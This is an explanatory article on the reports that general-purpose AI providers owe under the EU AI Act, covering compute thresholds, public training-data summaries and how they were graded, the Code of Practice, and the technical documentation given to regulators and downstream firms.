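# Transparency reports owed by the largest AI providers under the EU AI Act, and what they reveal

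## Who must report, to whom and since when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Chapter V requires the provider of such a model, the company that places it on the EU market under its own name, to document the model and pass on parts of that documentation. Providers from outside the EU owe the same reports and must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

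Providers' summaries of the content used for training are public. Companies that build another provider's model into their own AI systems, known as downstream providers, receive technical documentation. Most of the information about large-scale risk goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and confidentiality rules keep it there.

### The two tiers

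The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and sets no numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not count, because it does one narrow job. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

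Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act. It must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities, give documentation to downstream providers, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content on the AI Office's template (the training summary). A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information is exempt from the first two duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that, to qualify, the provider must not monetise the model, although the guidelines allow optional paid support.

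The second tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples.

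*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts further duties on providers of these systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models, so a company that releases the weights of one has the same duties as a company that keeps them private.

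### The 10^25 threshold

According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model enters the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

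For many language models the sum is short. The guidelines give an approximation for dense models, those that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model reads. The factor of six comes from the arithmetic of training: each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

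6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 80% over the threshold, which the model would have crossed after about 8.3 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same full dataset would come to 6.3 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 1.54 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.7 × 10^23, a sixtieth of the threshold.

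A provider can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30% around the reported estimate.

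A provider's compute total must include fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, the compute that trained the parent model. Because of this last exclusion, a small model can acquire a good part of a large one's ability while its own total stays under 10^25, and then only designation can bring it into the stricter tier.

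A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, and Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely take on duties of their own. The Commission interprets the Act as imposing them only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. Even then, the company has to document only its changes.

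### Notification, and a list that has yet to appear

*Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text gives the provider of a systemic-risk model two weeks to notify the Commission from the moment the model meets the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. Since companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use for as long as it develops the model.

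A provider can contest the classification in the same notification. It bears the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its training compute. The obvious evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as architecture, data curation and expected tool use. The Commission considers that safeguards such as filters count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk but cannot change the classification, because the model still poses the risk they are meant to contain.

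A provider whose model only just exceeds the compute threshold probably has the best case for being released from the duties. High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, and the Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model because of its capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons. A provider that should have notified the Commission but didn't may have its model designated and also be fined.

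Article 52 does not make these notifications public, but it obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began, no such list appears to be public. Without it, outsiders cannot be certain which models belong to the stricter tier, and therefore which safety reports should exist. Outside estimates are a poor substitute because the largest providers seldom publish the parameter and token counts that the formula needs.

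### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Articles 53 and 55 are short and don't specify what counts as adequate compliance. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, written by thirteen independent experts, fills in much of the detail. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

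Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A signatory can therefore point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it meets the Act. The Commission will focus on whether the signatory follows the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. The Code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies. Only harmonised European standards can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

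For safety reporting, the Code goes beyond interpreting the Act. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models and reduce risks, but the only report to the AI Office it names is the one on serious incidents. The two main safety documents come from the Code. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) is a company-wide document on how the signatory assesses and limits systemic risk. The Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report) gives the AI Office the risk assessment of a single model and the reasons for releasing it.

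The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 names, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In September 2026 the list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not show which providers have a systemic-risk model, because several of the 21 are small firms and the Act also lets providers without such a model take on the safety commitments.

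Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign any chapter. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) attributes Meta's refusal to a concern that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list of signatories either.

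A company that stays out of the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which has not signed, owes a training summary for each new general-purpose model it places on the EU market, and if a model passes 10^25 FLOP, it also owes the notification and the Article 55 duties. A non-signatory need not write a Model Report, but under the guidelines the AI Office expects it to report its measures proactively and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. The guidelines also warn that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

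### The reports by audience and trigger

The table below lists the reports. The deadlines under the Code come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). "All providers" means all providers of general-purpose models.

| Audience | Report | Trigger | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Training summary | Release | All providers |
| Public | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | When needed to reduce systemic risk | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" |
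| Public | System card (a developer's own account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards) | Release | Nobody under the Act; developers publish it by choice or under other rules |
| Downstream providers | Technical documentation for integration | Release; under the Code, within 14 days of a request | All providers except exempt open-source ones |
| AI Office | Notification of a systemic-risk model | Reaching or foreseeing the threshold; two weeks | Providers of systemic-risk models |
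| AI Office | Framework | Ready within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; copy within five business days | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| AI Office | Model Report | Before release, with later updates | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident report | Incident; two days in cases that affect critical infrastructure | Providers of systemic-risk models |
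| AI Office, also on behalf of national authorities | Full technical documentation | Request | All providers except exempt open-source ones |
| AI Office | Answer to a request for information | Request | Any provider that receives one |

The only report that every provider must publish is about training data. The Act does not require a public document on risk, and the Code calls only for summaries, and only under certain conditions.

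The sources differ slightly on when downstream providers should receive documentation. The European Commission says model providers must offer it proactively, while the Code has downstream providers request it through a public contact address, with a 14-day limit for the response. Signatories fill in one template, the Model Documentation Form, for both audiences.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and search engines, requires further reports for ChatGPT. Article 50 of the AI Act is a labelling rule for AI systems and is separate from all of these reports. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at AI-generated content.

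### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Companies that were training a systemic-risk model for the EU market, or planning to, had two weeks to notify the Commission. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce the rules, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The law firm WSGR describes that year as one of support, information from providers and "technical compliance dialogues". Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate, demand changes and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

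The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

The Omnibus left the reporting duties of model providers in place. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and Articles 51, 52 and 53 have no such marks. When the Commission announced enforcement from 2 August 2026, it expressly included the stricter tier's additional obligations on systemic risk. The law firm WSGR told clients that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement.

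Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, the first and broadest stage of training, as part of the same model, so the 2027 deadline also covers later versions. For example, a late 2026 version built from the same pre-training run as a model first offered in early 2025 could still fall under the later deadline. Companies do not always disclose which pre-training run a new version comes from, so when a report is missing, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the provider has missed its deadline or still has time to comply.

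## The public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. Under Recital 107, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's rules, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider therefore has to account for every kind of data it used but need not describe any of them closely. It can name the main datasets, such as large databases or archives, and cover the rest in prose.

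The recital also states that the summary is for people with a legitimate interest in the data, such as copyright holders, who need it to enforce their rights under EU law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds consumers, researchers, companies that build on the model, and people whose personal data a provider may have used. Researchers may use the summary to study harms that come from the data, but the Commission does not mention systemic risk among the summary's purposes.

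The summary covers all stages of training, from the first large run to the final adjustments, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering. The provider must publish it by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Several models can share one summary if their entries would be identical. The summary for a version built on an earlier model needs to cover only the added data and link to the original summary.

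### The template, field by field

The template opens with the names of the provider and the model, any model it was derived from, and the date the model went on the EU market. The provider then ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The provider also lists the types of content (such as press articles or source code), the languages, and the date it last collected data.

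These bands are very wide. The blogger Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, doubts the value of a field that cannot separate a model trained on 12 trillion tokens from one trained on 50 trillion. Filled in for two such models, the text field looks like this:

| Size of text data | Model A (12 trillion tokens) | Model B (50 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
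| Less than 1 billion tokens | ☐ | ☐ |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | ☐ | ☐ |
| More than 10 trillion tokens | ☒ | ☒ |

A reader sees only the ticks, which are identical, although model B had more than four times as much text. The difference can matter for the Act's own classification. If both models have 100 billion parameters and read their data once, the Commission's formula for training compute gives:

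Model A: 6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Model B: 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Model A is below the threshold for systemic-risk models, and model B is at three times it. A provider may write an approximate size in another unit instead of ticking a band, but does not have to. Maynard found Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark in the same top band as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

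The main part of the template concerns the sources of the data:

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link of each large dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences; type of data | Licensors and works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
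| Crawled websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers; dates; kinds of site; top 10% of domains | Remaining domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it comes from the model or from other services; which services; type of data | Amounts and retention periods |
| Synthetic data | Type of data; names of the models that generated it, if on the market; information on other models | Amounts |
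| Anything else, such as scanned books or human feedback | A description in prose | Amounts |

The template requires the provider to name and, where possible, link every "large" public dataset, so Maynard's post is wrong to state that it requires no dataset names. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a given type, such as text, so at most 33 datasets per type can qualify. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens, and a collection as big as two million full-length books could go unnamed.

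The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about the use. That reasoning works better for a publisher that negotiated its own licence than for an author whose publisher or collecting society negotiated it.

For websites, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that crawled two million domains would list 200,000, and a small one 1,000. The European Federation of Journalists objected that providers need to reveal only this top tenth. Since large sites hold far more text than small ones, the top tenth probably accounts for most of the material, but a local newspaper or a personal blog may well fall outside it. The Commission recommends but does not require that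 providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

The Commission did not settle how to measure the amount of content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that it could mean file size, tokens or something else. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reports that it is also unclear whether the 10% applies to each type of data or to the total. Video files are much larger than text, so in a single ranking by file size, video platforms could push news sites off the list. The template requires the list to be representative across types of data but gives no method.

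The domain list also covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. A provider that takes its web text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, reports the archive as a public dataset and does not have to list its domains.

The last part of the template deals with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Providers must describe how they respected these opt-outs, including which opt-out protocols they follow. They must also describe in general terms the measures, such as keyword lists or classifiers, that they use to keep out illegal material, including child sexual abuse images and terrorist content.

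### Grading the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) present a method for grading completed templates on two scales. The transparency scale covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness scale covers whether people can find and open the document and understand it well enough to act on it. They presented the work, which Mozilla funded, at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

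Each of the 242 questions belongs to one of the two scales. An evaluator gives 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient or missing one, then multiplies the result by a weight for importance. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the weights run from 1 to 25, and the final score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. On a scale with just two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a provider would score 96% (25/26) for sufficiently answering only the first and 4% for sufficiently answering only the second. Questions that do not apply to a model are excluded. An A+ requires a score of at least 95%, a C+ at least 60%, a C at least 50% and a D+ at least 40%, while anything below 25% is an F.

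In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries and found four, plus a document from Microsoft that resembled the template:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
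| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost points because its developers referred readers to other documents for details of public datasets. Microsoft never labelled its Phi-4 document as the summary required by the Act, so its grades may be harsh. Still, the document had no section on user data, and where the template requires information on the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all laws on personal information. The Swiss team was the only provider with a published summary that had responded to the researchers' request to discuss the results. It accepted the faults they had found and planned to correct them in its next summary.

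The scores measure how well a provider fills in the form, not how much the public learns about the data. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information, and earned an A for usefulness without having to name a licensor. The evaluators also can't compare a summary with the actual training data, so they assume that an entry is correct unless something contradicts it. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement and had not yet tested the method with rightsholders or regulators.

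The search found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, though some of these companies had described their data briefly elsewhere. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, reproduces OpenAI's account for GPT-5, a single sentence naming publicly available internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. The researchers were unconvinced and argued that if small open-source teams could comply, well-funded companies could too. They suspected that the large developers were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

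### The count in December 2026

The approach of enforcement seems to have led more providers to publish summaries. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. In early December its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64 and was still evaluating 16. All the large American developers that had published nothing in January now had at least one summary on the list, and so did Mistral.

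The grades of these companies remain well below those of the best small open developers:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and five others | C+ | D+ |
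| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 and five other entries | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |

Part of the gap comes from differences in data sources. The developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 did not crawl the web themselves and used no commercially licensed or user data, so they could answer "no" to much of the template. A company that crawls the web and collects data from several products has more to explain and more chances to lose points. But company size alone does not decide the grade. Nvidia earned a B for transparency with its Nemotron 3 family, while the much smaller Midjourney got a D.

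The tracker also lists 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, need a summary but don't appear to have one. Google accounts for 14 of them, Anthropic for six, OpenAI for four and Meta for none. The list includes Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not necessarily violations, because a related model's summary may cover some of the 46 and others may fall under the 2027 deadline for older models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and if Sol derives from Luna and its training data does not differ significantly, OpenAI may not owe a second one.

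The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) shows most clearly why the grades were low. As of August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl but didn't specify which of its dated releases they had used. Mistral didn't name its crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. Google used one document for a family of models, even where the models and their training differed considerably. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. In the illegal content section of its Grok summary, xAI described no measures against child sexual abuse material.

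The missing domain lists are the most serious of these faults, because the template plainly requires them and a narrative description cannot replace them. The Commission has begun to follow up, and in late August it asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

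### No register, no audit, no proportions, no reasons

Several complaints would remain even if providers completed the template perfectly. One is that nobody keeps an official register of the summaries. Maynard found PDFs from Google, Meta and OpenAI, a plain text file from Microsoft, and an interactive page for SmolLM3, where he had to extract the answers from the source code. Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to run a central portal. The European Commission plans to offer the template as an online form, but this would not by itself create a register. The Commission relies on each provider to display the summary clearly on its own website. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, who know what to look for, found several summaries only by accident.

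No one routinely checks the summaries against the data. The AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and, if not, fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not investigate work by work whether a provider used particular content, a limit the Commission takes from recital 108. Checking every work in trillions of tokens would be impossible, but the AI Office could compare a sample of a provider's records with its summary.

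In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how a disclosure rule can fail without checks. They call this the enforcement gap, one of three fallacies they see in data transparency laws. They mainly compare these laws with American food labelling. In a random sample in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped random sampling. Training data is harder to verify than vitamin content, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it. AI companies also have a reason to stay vague, because a frank disclosure may become evidence in a copyright suit. The EU's potential fines give them a stronger reason to comply than California's comparable law, AB 2013, does, but only if the AI Office can recognise a false or empty answer.

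The Commission deliberately left proportions out of the summary, so a provider that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single collection. It decided to keep the exact mix of sources confidential and to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticises the decision to replace the precise figures it had proposed with broad ranges. In its December 2025 article, it also disputes that full summaries would reveal real trade secrets, arguing that all the major developers draw on essentially the same body of public data.

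That argument is convincing for the domain lists. If every company crawls much the same sites, a list of them reveals little. The argument is weaker for proportions, because how competitors filter and weight the same raw material can still set their models apart. Reporting each source's share in broad bands would be a reasonable compromise, since it would show whether a source was central or marginal without revealing the exact mix.

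Orr (2026) makes a different criticism in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that a list of contents does not show why a developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on web crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of institutions. In Orr's view, people can hardly contest a dataset if they see only the result of these decisions. The template has fields for the purpose and behaviour of crawlers, but the Commission's examples of behaviour concern access, such as paywalls and opt-out files, rather than selection. If developers had to give reasons, they could write plausible justifications after the fact, which would be even harder to verify than a list of domains.

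### Copyright, privacy and user data

Copyright holders stand to gain the most from the summary. A newspaper publisher that wants to know whether a provider used its articles can look for its domain in the list of crawled sites. If the provider used Common Crawl, the publisher can search the relevant release of that archive for its pages. It can also block the named crawlers in future and compare the provider's opt-out protocols with the one on its own site. The first two steps, which would show past use, fail without domain lists and release dates. The publisher then has only a general idea of the provider's practices and can ask for details, which the provider may choose whether to give.

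Shen and colleagues would call this a specification gap, a mismatch between a rule's goal and the information it makes available. They match each goal of data transparency to the least disclosure that would achieve it. Descriptions of datasets are enough for a consumer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. A person who wants to know whether their own work or personal information was in the training set needs what the paper calls membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was included. They found no current policy that requires it. The Commission's recommendation that providers answer questions about individual domains comes closest, but it covers only whole websites and providers can ignore it.

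Even accurate information may change little. This is the impact gap, the third fallacy in the paper. The summary can help a rightsholder decide whether to complain or sue, but even if a company is known to have used an article, a court would still have to judge whether that use was lawful.

The template's questions about user data are among the few that produce direct answers. Providers must state separately whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and on data from their other services. OpenAI and Meta report using user data, according to Maynard, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 report none. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 refers to data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex but excludes logs of interactions with the model. Many ChatGPT users will find it hard to apply that distinction to their own chats. Customers can use the answers to compare companies,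 but not to find out how much data a company took or whether a particular person's messages were included. The European Commission refers people to the companies' privacy statements for such details.

### Little about systemic risk

The summary contains almost nothing about systemic risk. The template has no field for training compute, parameters, dangerous abilities, safety tests or safeguards, and a provider does not have to state whether its model belongs to the stricter tier. A perfect grade on the AI Accountability Lab's scales therefore does not show how safe a model is.

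The section on removing content covers material that is illegal under EU law. A published paper on how a virus spreads is legal, and so is most writing about software vulnerabilities, although both could add to abilities that the Act's safety rules are meant to control. A developer that removed all such papers from its data would not have to report the removal. The Commission also states that the section does not cover data choices made to increase a model's capability, which a risk analyst would most want to see.

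The synthetic data field is the most useful for such an analyst because it can reveal that a provider distilled its model from a larger one. The provider must name the larger model if it is on the market, so a reader may learn that an apparently modest model was distilled from one in the stricter tier. If the larger model is the provider's own and unreleased, the provider need only describe it in general terms.

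## The technical documentation kept for regulators and for companies that build on a model

Article 53(1)(a) and (b) require technical documentation that includes a model's parameter count and training compute, neither of which appears in the public training summary. A provider prepares one set of documents for the AI Office and national authorities and another for downstream providers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives the minimum contents of the authorities' set. It covers the model's intended tasks, release date, distribution, architecture, parameters and licence, then its training process, data, compute and energy use. The level of detail may vary with the model's size and risk. The list for downstream providers, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter. It omits compute, energy and the design of the training process, and adds practical matters such as the maximum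 length of an input.

The Code of Practice combines both lists in one template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who may see each item:

| Items | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release dates, any model it was adapted from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
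| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Intended or prohibited uses, suitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution channels | All, with level of access | All, with level of access | Those open to them |
| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Design of the model and its training, reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
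| Types and broad origin of data, methods of cleaning it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How data was selected, subjects covered, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days | Range | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

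For the authorities, "yes" means that providers supply the item from the Form only on request. Providers should make the items meant for companies that build on the model available without waiting to be asked.

Take a dense model with 150 billion parameters that a provider trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, that is about 42 days. The three audiences would see:

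| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.0 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | – |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Training time | 40 days; 400,000 H100 days | 1 to 3 months | – |

The AI Office can check these figures against each other. Parameters and tokens give one estimate of compute, and chip-days give another, so a provider that understated its compute would have to adjust several entries to match. A downstream provider can't tell whether the model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it guesses that the model was trained on 5 to 20 trillion tokens, its compute estimate ranges from 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

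The Form gives downstream providers less precise information about parameters than the Act seems to require. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", but the Form gives only one of eight ranges, the highest being anything over a trillion. The likely justification is Article 53, which makes the downstream documentation subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Requests, answers and old versions

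*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out the procedure in three measures. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market, and may use either the Form or its own format. It must update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. An investigator in 2034 could therefore see what a provider recorded about a model in 2026.

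Under Measure 1.2, the signatory publishes contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request access to the documentation. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, may ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks at that time, and sets the deadline for the response. National authorities go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk AI system whose provider did not make the underlying model.

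Downstream providers may also ask for information beyond the Form if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The signatory has 14 days to answer, unless there are exceptional circumstances, and may protect its trade secrets. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), both the deadline and the emphasis on trade secrets were new in the Code's final version.

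Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended changes.

The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this documentation. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on openness, shows how little a signatory may choose to disclose. In late 2025 it gave Mistral 0 for information on how the company acquires data, and quoted its statement that it does not "communicate on our training datasets". Mistral has since published a training summary. Outsiders can grade these summaries, but not the completed Forms unless providers publish them.

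OpenAI and Google have both set up contact points for model documentation. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is a web page where visitors first select their role. OpenAI's customer guide, *EU AI Act*, links to public system cards and training summaries but directs anyone who wants the model documentation to a request form. Requiring a request fits poorly with the rule that providers should make the items meant for companies that build on a model available without being asked, although OpenAI's ordinary developer pages may already cover some of them.

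### The exemption for open-source models

A provider that meets the Act's conditions for open-source release does not have to keep either set of documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission (2025) justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research, innovation and growth, and that an open release already provides transparency because anyone can count the parameters, study the architecture and test the model on their own computers.

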